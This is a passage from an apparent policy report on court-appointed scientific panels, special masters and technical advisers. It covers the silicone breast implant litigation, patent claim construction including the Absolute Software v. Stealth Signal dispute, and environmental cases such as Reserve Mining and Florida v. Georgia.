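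The manufacturers asked Judge Jones to exclude the plaintiffs' experts on systemic disease. To find advisers, he appointed his first cousin, Richard Jones, as special master. Richard Jones was a retired biochemistry professor and former acting president of Oregon Health Sciences University. The judge confirmed beforehand that his cousin had no ties to the parties and had taken no position on implants, and neither side objected. Judge Jones told Hooper and colleagues that the relationship had caused no problems. The appointment was still an avoidable risk, because anyone who disliked the result would have had an easy reason to distrust it. Lawyers on both sides complained that they had little say in choosing the advisers and knew little about them.

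Richard Jones started with about 75 names. He checked for bias by telephone and asked serious candidates to state that they had no involvement in the litigation. Most of Oregon's rheumatologists, who treat connective tissue disease, had endorsed a newspaper article saying implants did not cause it, which ruled them out, so he recruited one from Seattle. His first choice of epidemiologist withdrew over a conflict of interest, so he turned to Merwyn Greenlick, who had been helping him screen candidates. An immunologist completed the original group. No local toxicologist was able or willing to serve, and the judge later added a biochemist instead.

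In August 1996 the judge held a four-day hearing, with one day for each scientific field. He dropped the usual rules about objecting to evidence and limited the lawyers to scientific questions, so they could not ask about bias or research funding. The lawyers, the judge and the advisers all questioned the two sides' experts. Each side then submitted videotaped closing arguments.

After the hearing the judge gave the advisers five written questions, which Jones (1996), in *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp*, prints in full. In outline, he asked:

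1. Did each expert use reasoning and methods that the expert's field generally accepts, or that qualify in some other way?
2. Were the data reliable?
3. If epidemiological studies were missing or inconclusive, could other evidence, such as animal experiments or clinical experience, justify a conclusion about the cause?
4. Did the methods and data support the expert's conclusion?
5. Did the data apply to the disease in these cases?

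Both sides had suggested questions, and the judge gave the advisers nearly all of those too and told them to answer any they thought useful. The advisers wished he had told them what he wanted before the hearing. One said that "the most difficult part was knowing the assignment". The fourth question confused them most. *Daubert* required judges to assess an expert's methods rather than the conclusions, and some lawyers urged the advisers to do the same, but in science the two are hard to separate.

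The judge had not planned to let the lawyers question the advisers and had told the immunologist this when she agreed to serve. The plaintiffs asked for the protections of Rule 706, and he partly gave way. Three days after the advisers delivered their reports, the lawyers could question them about the scientific basis of their findings. Almost all the plaintiffs' lawyers and several of the manufacturers' lawyers thought this was too little. One adviser agreed and said there should have been full depositions.

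Three of the four reports gave the plaintiffs' experts little support. The immunologist and the rheumatologist were the most critical. The biochemist accepted the methods of the chemical studies but called some of the work poorly documented and "of clearly debatable value". Greenlick, who wrote the fourth report, was more favourable. He thought the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had generally used reasoning and methods normal in their field.

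The judge excluded the epidemiologists' testimony anyway, because he found it unreliable. He objected more generally that the plaintiffs' expert testimony had not been peer reviewed and conflicted with the scientific consensus. Oregon law also required the plaintiffs to show that implants had more likely than not caused their illness. To put this standard in statistical terms, he followed an appeal court's ruling on Bendectin, a drug that some women had taken in pregnancy. If one baby in 1,000 has a certain defect without the drug, the plaintiffs must show a rate above two in 1,000 with it. At exactly two, half of the affected babies would have had the defect anyway, so there is only an even chance that the drug caused any one case. In general, if exposed people get a disease at RR times the normal rate, the share of their cases due to the exposure is (RR − 1)/RR, which is above one half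 only if RR is above 2.

None of the 16 epidemiological studies the plaintiffs relied on showed a high enough risk. A study that found a 50% increase in risk would be evidence of real harm but would fail this test, because only a third of the cases among exposed women would be due to the implants.

Greenlick and the judge could both have been right about the size of the risk. The judge asked Greenlick whether the epidemiologists had reasoned properly, but had to decide for himself whether their results were strong enough for the law. Greenlick's report is harder to reconcile with the finding that the epidemiologists' testimony was unreliable. Still, the judge told the researchers that all four reports had reached essentially the same conclusion, which makes the panel sound more united than it was. Several plaintiffs' lawyers thought his ruling contradicted at least one adviser. They could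 see the disagreement only because he had made the advisers write separately, without exchanging drafts.

On 18 December 1996 the judge excluded all the plaintiffs' expert testimony that implants caused systemic disease. Sanders and Kaye (1997), in *Expert Advice on Silicone Implants*, wrote that the court had "made legal history". The judge delayed the ruling's effect until the national panel had reported, so that the plaintiffs could ask him to reconsider. The cases then settled, and no appeal court reviewed what he had done.

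### How the national panel came about

One of the manufacturers had suggested a national panel in 1994. Judge Pointer refused because he expected it to be expensive and thought the science was changing too fast. Two years later the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for one, and this time the manufacturers objected. The plaintiffs feared a series of local panels like Oregon's, each of which might exclude their experts before a jury heard them. One of their lawyers described the request as an act of desperation. As in Mazur's science court trials, the losing side wanted a hearing. Mazur could not compel the other side to take part, but Pointer overruled the manufacturers and went ahead.

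He left the search to six people: a law professor, a mathematician, a physicist with legal training and three doctors, including Richard Jones. They talked to hundreds of scientists over six months and spent about half their time on conflicts of interest. They rejected anyone who had studied the effects of breast implants, testified about them or taken a public position. Candidates had to sign a form modelled on one from the National Academy of Sciences, which brought out facts that long telephone calls had missed. One candidate had reported no conflicts by telephone but later revealed that he had testified for a manufacturer six months earlier for a five-figure sum. He then declined to sign.

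The group nominated one person for each of four fields, and Pointer accepted all of them: Betty Diamond (immunology), Barbara Hulka (epidemiology), Nancy Kerkvliet (toxicology) and Peter Tugwell (rheumatology). Each had turned the job down at least once. The selectors had told candidates to expect four to six hours of work a week for about a year.

The selectors' rule was much like Kantrowitz's preference for judges from neighbouring fields. Its drawback was that none of the four had ever worked on silicone, so they had to learn the subject from the documents the two sides sent, which filled more than 35 feet of shelf. Pointer eventually made each side rank its 40 most important articles for each expert.

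### What the panel did and found

Pointer asked the panel in writing whether existing research gave "a reliable and reasonable scientific basis" for concluding that implants cause or worsen a list of diseases and symptoms. Pointer also asked whether other scientists would see a contrary opinion as legitimate disagreement. The second question suited a small panel because a court can learn from the answer how settled the science is, as well as what four people think.

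The judge told the panel to use the normal standard of proof in their own fields. One plaintiffs' lawyer thought this was a mistake, because scientists demand more certainty than a civil court does. The objection is sound in principle, since a scientist may refuse to call something a cause when the evidence makes it only probable. But the standard probably made little difference here, because Hulka found no association between implants and any of the connective tissue diseases, rather than a suspicious link that fell short of proof.

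The panel heard from the parties' experts at a two-day conference and later ran a second meeting itself, while Pointer sat in the audience. A manufacturer's lawyer said the experts were more candid in front of fellow scientists and admitted things they would not normally have admitted in a deposition.

The rest of the work was less orderly. Both sides had objected to a chairperson, so nobody was in charge of dividing the tasks or producing the report. Pointer appointed a Denver lawyer, John Kobayashi, to represent the panel and handle its communications. To keep the scientists' conversations confidential, Kobayashi asked them to talk only on a special telephone line with a lawyer listening. They found this awkward and soon went back to calling and emailing each other directly. One panel member followed the official procedure for consulting two colleagues. After learning that the lawyers for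 both sides had received the colleagues' names, the panel member was reluctant to ask anyone else.

The panel's four members each wrote a chapter of its November 1998 report, and all four signed the whole report. They found no reliable scientific basis for concluding that silicone implants cause the diseases in question. Kerkvliet's review of animal studies found that silicone did not change how often autoimmune disease occurred or how severe it was. Diamond found that many of the human immune studies were badly designed, with poorly chosen comparison groups, and saw no sign that silicone caused an abnormality. Tugwell noted that many of the complaints in the rheumatology studies are common in the general population.

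### Eight days of questions and a $500 donation

Under Pointer's original order, the panel's main product was to be videotaped testimony that courts across the country could play at trial, but several panel members thought their job ended with the report. In February 1999 each side could question each scientist for up to three hours, but had to send the questions in advance. In April the scientists testified on camera for eight days in a row.

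The plaintiffs asked for the panel's notes, drafts and messages. The manufacturers replied that these should stay private, like an arbitrator's deliberations. Pointer disagreed, because the panel members were witnesses, not decision-makers. He still protected them quite well. He read some of the disputed notes himself, ruled that they had no value to anyone, and made the lawyers show good reason before using others. Some of the scientists were indignant anyway. One thought the report should be judged on its scientific merit, and said that "science was not served by this adversarial proceeding".

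The questioning also uncovered a conflict of interest. One panel member had asked manufacturers for money to support a medical conference unrelated to implants. During the screening, this member had disclosed $5,000 from one manufacturer but not $500 from another. Further questioning revealed a $750 fee for attending a half-day conference and other contacts with the second manufacturer. A foreign subsidiary of that company was also funding work by a statistician who had helped the panel member with the report.

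The story reached the national press. About a week before the videotaped testimony, the plaintiffs asked Pointer to dismiss the whole panel and withdraw its report. He refused on 19 April, the day before taping began. He found that the contacts had not affected the panel member's work and that the instructions were partly to blame. The screening form required panel members to report new conflicts to the selection group, which no longer existed. Nobody had screened the panel members' assistants. Pointer had allowed contact with manufacturers on unrelated matters because a ban would have excluded many of the best-qualified academics. At least one member would have refused to serve under a stricter rule.

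The panel member threatened to resign if the lawyers asked about the allegations. Pointer ruled that Rule 706 gave the plaintiffs the right to ask, and after a tense overnight adjournment the member answered all their questions. He later described a "cultural chasm" between scientists, who criticise research on its merits, and lawyers, who also look for the researcher's motives.

Pointer's finding that the money did not matter is convincing. The sums were small, and the other three scientists, writing separate chapters, reached the same conclusion as the one who had received money. But the affair would have been easy to prevent, and it gave the plaintiffs their best argument against a report to which they had few scientific answers. Pointer said afterwards that he should have put the rules on conflicts in writing and repeated them from time to time.

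### Did the findings hold up?

Hooper and colleagues report that both panels' findings agreed with later independent scientific reviews, and cite the Institute of Medicine's 1999 volume *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants*. This agreement is good evidence that the panels read the research as other competent scientists did, but weaker evidence that they were right, because the reviews came only a year or so apart and must have relied on many of the same studies. The Institute's volume even has an appendix on the national panel's report. The two panels were also not fully independent of each other, since Richard Jones had helped choose both.

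The national report changed the lawsuits even though it was not a ruling. Cases went on settling at about the same rate, but for less money, because claims for systemic disease lost their value and dropped out of the negotiations. Women could still claim for local injuries, such as a ruptured implant or hardened scar tissue, which Pointer had told the panel not to consider. Howard Erichson, a law professor, thinks the mere prospect of a report also helped push the plaintiffs to settle with the manufacturer Dow Corning for $3.2 billion. That is a large sum for a company whose product, on the panel's reading, had not been shown to cause systemic disease, which suggests that local injuries and the risk of jury trials were still strong reasons to pay.

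Other judges cited the report, usually along with other scientific reviews, when they excluded testimony about systemic disease. In one case a federal judge would not let the jury hear the panel's findings, and the jury awarded the plaintiff $10 million. The judge later overturned the award because no reliable scientific evidence supported it.

The videotapes had much less effect than the written report, which Pointer had regarded as an intermediate step. One panel member said of the tapes, "I see them sitting on a shelf." Editing them had cost another $165,000 by December 2000, and they were still unfinished in March 2001, when most of the cases had already settled.

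Most panel members thought they could have finished in a year with firmer deadlines. In 1997 Business Insurance's *Judge Convenes Medical Panel to Assess Breast Implant Claims Part 22* quoted a warning that the work of such a panel "ages quickly" as science moves on. Three years was tolerable for implants because the disputed products were already in women's bodies and, unlike AI models, would not change within months.

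Hulka and fellow panel members published an account in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2000. Even after going through depositions, they wanted courts to use such panels more often, because they bring "unbiased information about complex scientific and medical issues into the courtroom". All the members told the researchers that they would consider serving again, though perhaps under different conditions. Lawyers for the manufacturers, whom the report favoured, found it very useful, while most of the plaintiffs' lawyers saw little use in it. Hooper and colleagues recommend such panels only for extraordinary cases, and advise judges to put the experts' duties in writing, set a budget, and warn scientists about cross-examination before they accept.

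### Lists of willing experts

Around 2000, two organisations tried to make experts easier to find, so that judges would have less need to rely on friends or relatives. The American Association for the Advancement of Science set up a project called Court Appointed Scientific Experts to look for suitable scientists and engineers when federal judges asked. Duke University's Private Adjudication Center developed a registry, starting with medical experts, that state courts, government agencies, arbitrators and mediators could use as well.

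Hess (2001), in *Judges Cooperating with Scientists*, worried that judges might appoint technical advisers often if the Association's project let them get one just by asking for a list. No federal rule gave the parties a right to question these advisers, and appeal courts rarely overturn such appointments. Hess wanted Congress or the courts to adopt safeguards like those in Rule 706.

Judges do not seem to have started appointing large numbers of advisers. A later legal handbook, *Court-Appointed Experts Under Fed. R. Evid. 706*, still describes federal courts as generally reluctant to appoint their own experts, though it sees growing use in bankruptcy cases. The 1993 survey helps explain why. Only 14 of the 81 judges mentioned difficulty finding a neutral expert, and far more thought they should rarely need one.

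## Do special masters improve technical rulings in patent cases?

The breast implant scientists advised judges or gave evidence, and the judges wrote the rulings. A special master does more of the judge's work, and may even recommend the decision. Patent lawsuits are a good test of how well this works on technical questions, because judges use masters there much more than in most lawsuits and researchers have counted the outcomes.

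A patent ends with numbered "claims", which define what its owner can stop other people from making or doing. In the United States, the judge decides what the words of a claim cover, even if a jury decides the rest of the case. This ruling, called claim construction, often settles who wins. Hartman and Krevans (2013), in *Counsel Courts Keep*, cite an estimate by federal trial judges that claim construction was central to more than 94% of their patent cases.

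### What Rule 53 allows

Under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can appoint a master for any task that both sides agree to. Without their agreement, a master can conduct part of a non-jury trial only if there is an "exceptional condition" or a difficult calculation of money. Since a 2003 revision, a judge can also appoint a master without both sides' agreement for work before or after the trial that no available judge in the district could do effectively and in time. Claim construction usually takes place before trial, so a judge can send it to a master under this provision even if one side objects.

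A special master must meet the same standards of impartiality as a judge and disclose any conflict in a sworn statement. Both sides can comment on the appointment and suggest candidates. The judge's order must set out the master's duties, pay and deadlines, which records to keep, how the judge will review the work, and when the master may talk privately with the judge or one side. The master can compel people to produce evidence. The parties pay the master, and the judge can charge more to the side that did more to make a master necessary.

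Rule 53 gives the parties no right to cross-examine the master, although they can cross-examine an expert appointed under Rule 706. Their main protection is the right to object to the master's report, normally within 21 days. The judge must then decide each disputed point of fact or law without deferring to the master, unless the parties have agreed to a weaker review of the facts.

### A dispute about stolen laptops

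Absolute Software and Stealth Signal sold rival programs for finding lost or stolen laptops. Each program installed a hidden "agent" that contacted a monitoring centre over the internet. Absolute sued in October 2004, and Stealth countersued over a patent it had licensed. In April 2007 the trial judge in Houston appointed David Johnson, a computer science professor at Rice University, to recommend how to interpret the disputed terms in four patents.

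In *Report and Recommendation on Claim Construction*, Johnson (2008) describes a hearing of a day and a half, followed by more written argument. One dispute was about Absolute's patents, which required the agent to send the centre "one or more of the global network communication links" between the laptop and the centre. Absolute said that one IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, was enough. Stealth said that the phrase meant the addresses of all the routers in between. Johnson told Stealth that "one or more" did not mean "all". He also rejected Absolute's definition, because he decided that a link was the connection between two machines, so identifying a link took two addresses.

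Johnson's report ran to 130 pages. Under the judge's order, the two sides had 20 days to object, and Johnson changed three definitions after reading their objections. The judge adopted the amended report in June 2009, 16 months after Johnson delivered it, and later ruled that neither company had infringed the other's patents.

Both companies appealed to the Federal Circuit, the court that hears patent appeals from all over the country. Its decision, written by Judge O'Malley (2011), in *Absolute Software, Inc. v. Stealth Signal, Inc*, left all the challenged definitions in place. The details are less flattering to the procedure:

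- **"Communication links".** Absolute had praised Johnson's "extraordinarily thorough and thoughtful analysis" and objected only to other parts of it. On appeal it attacked this definition. The court refused to consider the attack because it came too late, and Absolute's lawyer admitted that missing the deadline "was a mistake on our part".
- **"Semi-random rate".** Stealth's patent covered a program that calls the centre at such a rate. Johnson took this to mean one call at a random moment in each fixed period, such as a day or a week. The court agreed with the result but rejected his main reason for it.
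- **"Contacting" without "signaling".** Another of Absolute's patents covered an agent that contacts the centre without alerting the user. Johnson defined contacting as "getting in touch with or communicating with" the centre. Stealth's program beeped at the end of each exchange, and the trial judge thought this was enough to avoid infringement. The appeal court pointed to the word "or". The program got in touch silently, so it fitted the definition, whatever Johnson had meant by it.

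The court sent Absolute's side of the case back to Houston. One remaining question was whether Stealth's agent or some other part of the laptop supplied the second IP address. Each company had submitted a statement from its own expert, but neither expert had said which one did.

Johnson's definitions survived review, which is one of the four tests of a credible ruling. But the appeal court did not endorse his reasoning on any of these three points, and it never considered whether he was right about "communication links".

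Judges sometimes overrule special masters. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Versata Software, Inc.* (2020), a dispute over software for configuring vehicles, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan asked a master what "extending" meant in one of Versata's patents. Ford wanted the court to define it as adding information. Versata argued that the term's plain and ordinary meaning was enough, and the master agreed. At a later hearing, the judge gave Versata several chances to say what that plain meaning was, but it never gave a satisfactory answer. He also noticed that a drawing in the patent used the phrase "adding space", and he adopted Ford's definition. His review corrected the master's reading, but the companies had to argue the same point twice.

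### Counting the cases

The Federal Judicial Center asked two University of Illinois researchers to find out whether special masters help. *A Study of the Role and Impact of Special Masters in Patent Cases* (Kesan and Ball 2009) started with the 5,550 patent cases that ended in federal trial courts in 2005 and 2006. The words "special master" appeared in the docket, the court's log of a case, in 116 of them. The study excluded 27 cases in which the judge never appointed a master and four that settled too early or whose dockets did not show what the master did, leaving 85 cases.

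The masters worked on claim construction in 34 cases and on discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, in 27. They worked on patent infringement in only 10 cases and on patent validity in 7. All but one of the masters were lawyers, typically with three decades of experience. Most of those whose undergraduate subject was known had a technical degree, but only three of the masters were full-time professors, so Johnson was an unusual choice.

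Of the 28 masters' reports whose outcomes appear in the dockets, judges adopted 22 unchanged and 5 with changes, and rejected 1. However, masters wrote reports in 59 cases, so the outcome of about half the reports is unknown. An earlier study of masters in all kinds of federal lawsuit, *Special Masters' Incidence and Activity* (Willging, Hooper and colleagues, 2000), similarly found that judges had rejected the recommendations in only two of 58 reports.

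A judge may adopt a report simply because they trust it, so adoption is weak evidence that the report was right. Kesan and Ball therefore also looked at appeals. The last figure in the table is the product of the two above it.

| | Cases with a master | Patent cases lasting over 1,000 days | All patent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases appealed | 10% (8 of 83) | about 20% | about 10% |
| Share of appeals that at least partly succeeded | 38% (3 of 8) | about 40% | about 40% |
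| Share of all cases reversed at least in part | 3.6% (3 of 83) | 11.7% (183 of 1,560) | about 4% |

(Kesan and Ball use 83 cases here and 85 elsewhere, apparently because two ended before the master had done anything.)

In the comparison that favours masters, the reversal rate was 3.6% for cases with masters and 11.7% for long cases. Kesan and Ball chose long cases for the comparison because judges tend to appoint masters in difficult ones. Cases with a master lasted 1,321 days on average, compared with 444 days for patent cases in general. They report that the difference in reversals is significant at the 1% level, meaning a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time if masters made no difference.

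That is too strong. The standard test for comparing two proportions pools the groups to estimate a common reversal rate, here 186 out of 1,643 (11.3%), and gives a p-value of about 0.02. An unpooled version gives a p-value far below 0.01, but it is unreliable when one group has only three reversals.

The 83 cases were also not all independent. Fifteen had the same plaintiff and the same master, and Kesan and Ball say these may in a sense reflect one assignment. (A note to one of their tables gives the number as 17.) If the fifteen count as one case, and none of the three reversals was among them, p rises to about 0.06, which most researchers would not call significant.

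A bigger problem is that the comparison group includes only cases that lasted at least 1,000 days. Kesan and Ball say that this was roughly the median length of the cases with masters, so about half of those cases were shorter than every case in the comparison group. Shorter cases are less likely to reach an appeal. If all three reversals came from the 41 or so longer cases, the reversal rate among them would be about 7%. With so few cases, the gap between that and the comparison group's 11.7% could easily be due to chance.

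The figures for long cases do not fit together well either. If about 20% were appealed and about 40% of those appeals succeeded, the reversal rate should be around 8%, not 11.7%. Rounding could explain some of the gap, but the gap matters because a rate of 8% would not differ significantly from 3.6%.

The reversals were also not necessarily about the masters' work. Of the 34 cases in which a master dealt with claim construction, the appeal court reviewed that ruling in only one. It found the ruling partly wrong, but one case is too few to estimate an error rate.

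The laptop dispute suggests another reason masters might reduce reversals. A party that misses the deadline for objecting to a master's report can lose the right to raise the point on appeal. An error that nobody notices in those few weeks may then stand and count as a success in the statistics. Kesan and Ball do not discuss this possibility, but they warn that their data cannot show what masters caused. Judges found masters useful, and the cases with masters fared about as well on appeal as patent cases in general, but it is still unknown whether masters made the rulings more accurate.

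### Cost and delay

Josh Hartman and Rachel Krevans, lawyers at a large San Francisco firm, are sceptical of special masters in patent cases. The parties pay the master, argue their case, wait for the report, object to it, and then argue again before a judge who must consider the dispute afresh. Willging and colleagues found that masters typically charged $200 an hour in the late 1990s. In the 12 appointments for which they could find the total cost, the median was about $63,000, and a quarter cost at least $315,000.

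The lawyers they interviewed were less worried than this suggests. About half said that a master working before or during the trial had sped the case up, while the others saw no gain or thought the master had slowed it down. Most said the master had made the case more expensive, though some thought the money well spent. Nearly all, including some whose clients had lost, thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Most of these lawyers had agreed to have a master, usually in cases with a lot of money at stake. Judges were much less likely to appoint one when a party objected.

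Cases with masters last a long time, as Hartman and Krevans mention, but this is not evidence against using masters. Half of the cases in Kesan and Ball's sample had already been running for at least 475 days when the master joined, which is longer than the average patent case lasts.

A subtler drawback is that a judge who leaves claim construction to someone else may not learn the technology. The judge still has to run the trial and may need to adjust a definition halfway through. Something similar happened in Houston, where the trial judge relied on what he thought Johnson had meant by "contacting", but the appeal court went by the words themselves.

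### Who is really deciding?

The US Constitution gives federal cases to judges who are appointed for life, and appeal courts have resisted attempts to hand those cases to someone else. When a trial judge sent complicated antitrust cases to a master, the Supreme Court said in *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957) that complexity was "an impelling reason for trial before a regular, experienced trial judge". In 1998 another court cancelled the referral of part of the government's case against Microsoft. It said a judge faced with "deep technological mysteries" would do better to appoint an expert under Rule 706, because both sides could cross-examine the expert.

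Supporters of masters can answer that the judge makes the final decision on claim construction and must reconsider every point that a party objects to. Hartman and Krevans reply that a judge who appoints a master because the subject is unfamiliar may not be able to check the master's work. They would not appoint one for claim construction over a party's objection. The Ford case shows that a judge can check a master's work, at least when the dispute is about ordinary words and the patent contains a helpful drawing. A judge would find it much harder to catch a mistake that only an engineer could see.

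It is also unclear how much engineering most masters know. Hartman and Krevans point out that masters' technical training often stops at a bachelor's degree, and that lawyers who mainly write patent applications are used to reading claims more broadly than courts do. The Federal Circuit has rejected this kind of objection, reasoning that patent cases also raise complicated legal issues, which an experienced patent lawyer may be better suited to handle than an inventor.

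### Private conversations and repeat work

Special masters often talk privately with the judge or with one side. Willging and colleagues found this routine and mostly harmless, especially when the subject was scheduling or a possible settlement. But one lawyer said of a mediating master that "we never knew whether he was saying the same thing to the other side". In another case, private conversations led to a bitter attempt to remove the master. Banning private conversations has drawbacks too. One court-appointed expert who was not a lawyer had a single telephone call with the judge and felt "lonely and isolated".

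Rule 53 has a sensible answer to the objection about private conversations. Since 2003, it has required the order appointing a master to say when they are allowed, but many judges did not apply it. Kesan and Ball found the order in 56 cases, and only 38 of those orders said when private conversations were allowed. Only 22 explained how the judge would review the master's work, and 15 said what records the master had to keep.

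A few people also get much of the work. In the 85 cases, 44 people served as masters, and three of them account for 29 of the cases. Someone who hopes for the next appointment has a reason to please judges, and perhaps the law firms that suggest names. It is fair to reply that practice makes a better master, and that the fifteen linked cases make the concentration look worse than it was. But the parties may find it hard to complain. Some lawyers told Willging and colleagues that they would hesitate to object when a judge proposed a former law clerk.

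### Advisers in private, engineers on the bench

A judge who wants help without delegating anything can appoint a technical adviser. In *Reilly* (1988), the court described the role as a "sounding board". The adviser may not contribute evidence or look for facts outside the record. The court also called advisers a "near-to-last resort".

Consulting a technical adviser privately is quicker than using a special master because there is no report to argue over. It also leaves the losing side with little to appeal against, since nobody else knows what the adviser said. In *TechSearch v. Intel* (2002), the Federal Circuit adopted safeguards that Judge A. Wallace Tashima had proposed in a dissent two years earlier. Under these safeguards, the trial judge should choose the adviser openly, deal with any allegation of bias, define the job, forbid the adviser to use outside information, and disclose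 the advice through a report or a record of the conversations. The Oregon advisers in the breast implant cases had already gone further by answering the lawyers' questions.

TechSearch suspected that the adviser in its case had investigated independently, partly because the adviser had billed for research time and bought computer equipment. The court was not persuaded. Whichever side was right, a party should not have to work out from invoices what an adviser told the judge.

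Some European courts appoint technical experts as judges. At the German Federal Patent Court in Munich, which hears challenges to the validity of patents, a panel of five normally includes three judges trained in science or engineering, who vote like the others. Ordinary German courts, whose judges are lawyers, decide infringement. The Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023 and covers many European Union countries, hears both validity and infringement disputes. Its local panels have three legal judges and can add a technically qualified judge, which a party can request. Many of these technical judges work part-time and also practise as patent attorneys, so the court has to watch for conflicts of interest.

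Putting a technical judge on the panel removes the problem of delegation, because someone who understands the technology also has the authority to decide. The technical judge can question the parties' experts in open court and must join in a judgment that gives reasons. But nobody can cross-examine a judge, and if the only chemist on a panel is mistaken, the legally trained judges may not notice.

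It is hard to measure whether such panels decide better. Germany has no validity panels without engineers for comparison. The Unified Patent Court has local panels with and without technical judges, but a comparison would have the same problem as Kesan and Ball's if harder cases tend to get the technical judge. American evidence bears on a related idea, that judges improve if they specialise. *Judicial Experience and the Efficiency and Accuracy of Patent Adjudication* (Kesan and Ball, 2011) compared trial judges who had handled different numbers of patent cases, and found a "real but moderate case" for a specialised trial court. However, that result concerns experience with patent law, and a judge with plenty of such experience may still be unable to read source code.

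### Why words are easier than risks

Johnson found nearly everything he needed in the patents, the record of their passage through the patent office, some dictionaries, and the definitions each side proposed. He did not have to run an experiment or estimate a probability. A patent claim also means what the courts finally hold it to mean, so no later discovery could prove their definition of "communication link" wrong. A court's estimate of a risk, however, can turn out to be wrong even if every judge who reviews it agrees.

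The laptop case got harder when it moved from the meaning of words to how a program worked. Two experts did not answer whether Stealth's agent supplied the second address, but someone could have settled that by examining the software. If the court had also needed to know how often thieves would find the agent and disable it, no document would have contained the answer. Someone would have had to collect data on thieves and decide how much was enough, and the data could have become outdated if thieves changed their methods in the meantime.

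Arguments over AI include both sorts of question. People disagreed about what the danger threshold in Anthropic's first safety policy meant, and a special master could have answered that question of interpretation in a few weeks. The question of how much harm a model beyond that threshold would do is more like the one about the thieves.

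## How have courts judged disputed environmental harm?

Pollution lawsuits often force a court to estimate a risk before anyone has collected the data. In a case about Lake Superior, experts appointed by the judge ran quick studies, and an appeals court ordered the company to act even though the evidence fell short of proof. In a dispute between Florida and Georgia over river water, two special masters read the same trial record and disagreed about what it showed. In West Virginia, DuPont and the people suing it let three scientists do years of new research, mostly at DuPont's expense, and agreed in advance to accept the findings.

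### Fibres in Lake Superior

Reserve Mining processed taconite, a hard rock containing iron, at Silver Bay on the Minnesota shore of Lake Superior. It had a state permit from 1947 to discharge waste into the lake, and by the 1970s it was discharging about 67,000 tons a day, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Reserve Mining Company v. EPA*. The federal government sued in 1972. A year later, researchers found fibres resembling asbestos in the drinking water of Duluth, a city farther down the shore, and the focus of the case shifted from water pollution to cancer. Doctors knew that asbestos killed workers who inhaled a lot of it, but they did not know whether people could get cancer from drinking it or from breathing the much smaller amounts in Silver Bay's air.

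The two sides' scientists contradicted each other, so Judge Miles Lord appointed some of his own. According to the Eighth Circuit (1975), the regional federal appeal court, they helped him weigh the testimony and supervised studies of fibres in the air near Silver Bay, in the lake, and in tissue from Duluth residents who had died. These studies could show where the fibres had gone and roughly how many there were. One mineral in the waste served as a tracer for Reserve's discharge.

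The studies could not show whether anyone would fall ill, or how many. Rates of asbestos disease do not rise much until 15 to 20 years after first exposure, and the plant had opened only in the mid-1950s. The tissue study found few fibres, which was mildly reassuring, but small tissue samples can miss them. Arnold Brown of the Mayo Clinic, the court's main medical expert, testified that as a scientist he could not predict an increase in cancers, but that as a physician he was unhappy about having a known carcinogen in the environment. Kantrowitz would have allowed a science court judge to give the first opinion but not the second.

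On 20 April 1974 Judge Lord closed Reserve Mining's plant. He wrote in *United States v. Reserve Mining Company* that the discharge created "a serious health hazard" whose scope was "impossible to accurately quantify at this time". The appeal court soon suspended the closure. In June it kept the suspension in place for 70 days on condition that Reserve took prompt steps towards a remedy, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Reserve Mining Co. v. United States* (1974). A Washington Post article, reprinted in the Congressional Record, presented this as a loss for the government caused by its lack of "definite proof" of harm.

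In March 1975, the full Eighth Circuit took a different view in *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA*, upholding an injunction against the company but changing its terms. The judges did not think the evidence made harm more likely than not, but they thought it raised a "reasonable medical concern" that justified a remedy, though not an immediate shutdown. Resources for the Future's *Compromise on Taconite* reports that the court considered the danger neither "imminent" nor "certain", and that the plant produced 12% of the country's iron ore. Reserve had to clean up its air emissions and, within a reasonable time, start dumping its waste on land.

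Without settling the scientific question, the judges considered how bad the harm would be if the fibres were dangerous, how likely that was, and the burden each remedy would impose. A modest chance of widespread cancer was a good reason to pay for a dump on land, but a weaker reason to put about 3,000 people out of work overnight.

A ruling like this is hard to refute because the court said only that there was a risk, and it may have been right about that even if the cancers never came. Sigurdson and colleagues (1981) tracked cancer in Duluth and found no increase that they could attribute to the water, but six years after the ruling was early for diseases that take so long to appear.

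Reserve complied slowly. In 1976 the appeal court removed Judge Lord from the case for bias against the company. Reserve and the state agencies also fought over where to put the waste, until the state courts ruled for the company's preferred site, Mile Post 7. The Minnesota Supreme Court's *Reserve Mining Co. v. Minnesota Pollution Control Agency* gives the federal deadline for ending the dumping in the lake as 15 April 1980, eight years after the lawsuit began.

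### Two special masters and one trial record

When one American state sues another over water, the case goes straight to the Supreme Court. The justices do not normally hold trials, so they appoint a special master. Florida sued Georgia in 2013. The oyster fishery in Apalachicola Bay had collapsed the year before, and Florida blamed Georgia's farms and cities for taking too much water from the rivers that feed the bay. With less fresh water, the bay had become saltier, which suits oyster predators. Georgia blamed drought and Florida's own management of the fishery.

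Florida had to prove serious harm by "clear and convincing evidence". To meet this standard, the Court requires a claim to be highly probable, which is stricter than "more likely than not".

The first special master, Maine lawyer Ralph Lancaster, heard more than 40 witnesses in late 2016. Much of the technical evidence came from rival models of the river system. Florida's hydrologists estimated that Georgia consumed a great deal of water, and that capping its use would send an extra 1,500 to 2,000 cubic feet per second downstream. Georgia's experts estimated much lower consumption. They also argued that little of the extra water would reach Florida when it was needed, because the federal Army Corps of Engineers could hold it back at dams along the way.

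In February 2017 Lancaster recommended that the Court dismiss the case, which avoided a choice between the models. He thought Florida had suffered real harm, and he was scathing about how little Georgia had done to limit irrigation. But the Corps was not a party, so the Court could not order it to release the water, and in his view Florida had not proved that a cap on Georgia's water use alone would help.

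In June 2018 the Supreme Court rejected this recommendation by five votes to four. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the majority that Lancaster had been too strict in requiring Florida to prove at that stage, by clear and convincing evidence, that a workable remedy existed. The majority sent the case back for findings on questions Lancaster had left open, including how much water Georgia took and how much a cap would help. The four dissenters thought the evidence already showed that Florida should lose.

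The justices then appointed Paul Kelly, a federal appeal court judge from New Mexico. He heard legal argument but no new witnesses, and worked from the record of Lancaster's trial. In December 2019 he also recommended ruling against Florida, but for broader reasons. He found that Florida had not proved that Georgia caused its losses, that Georgia's water use was reasonable, and that the benefits of a cap would not substantially outweigh the harm to Georgia.

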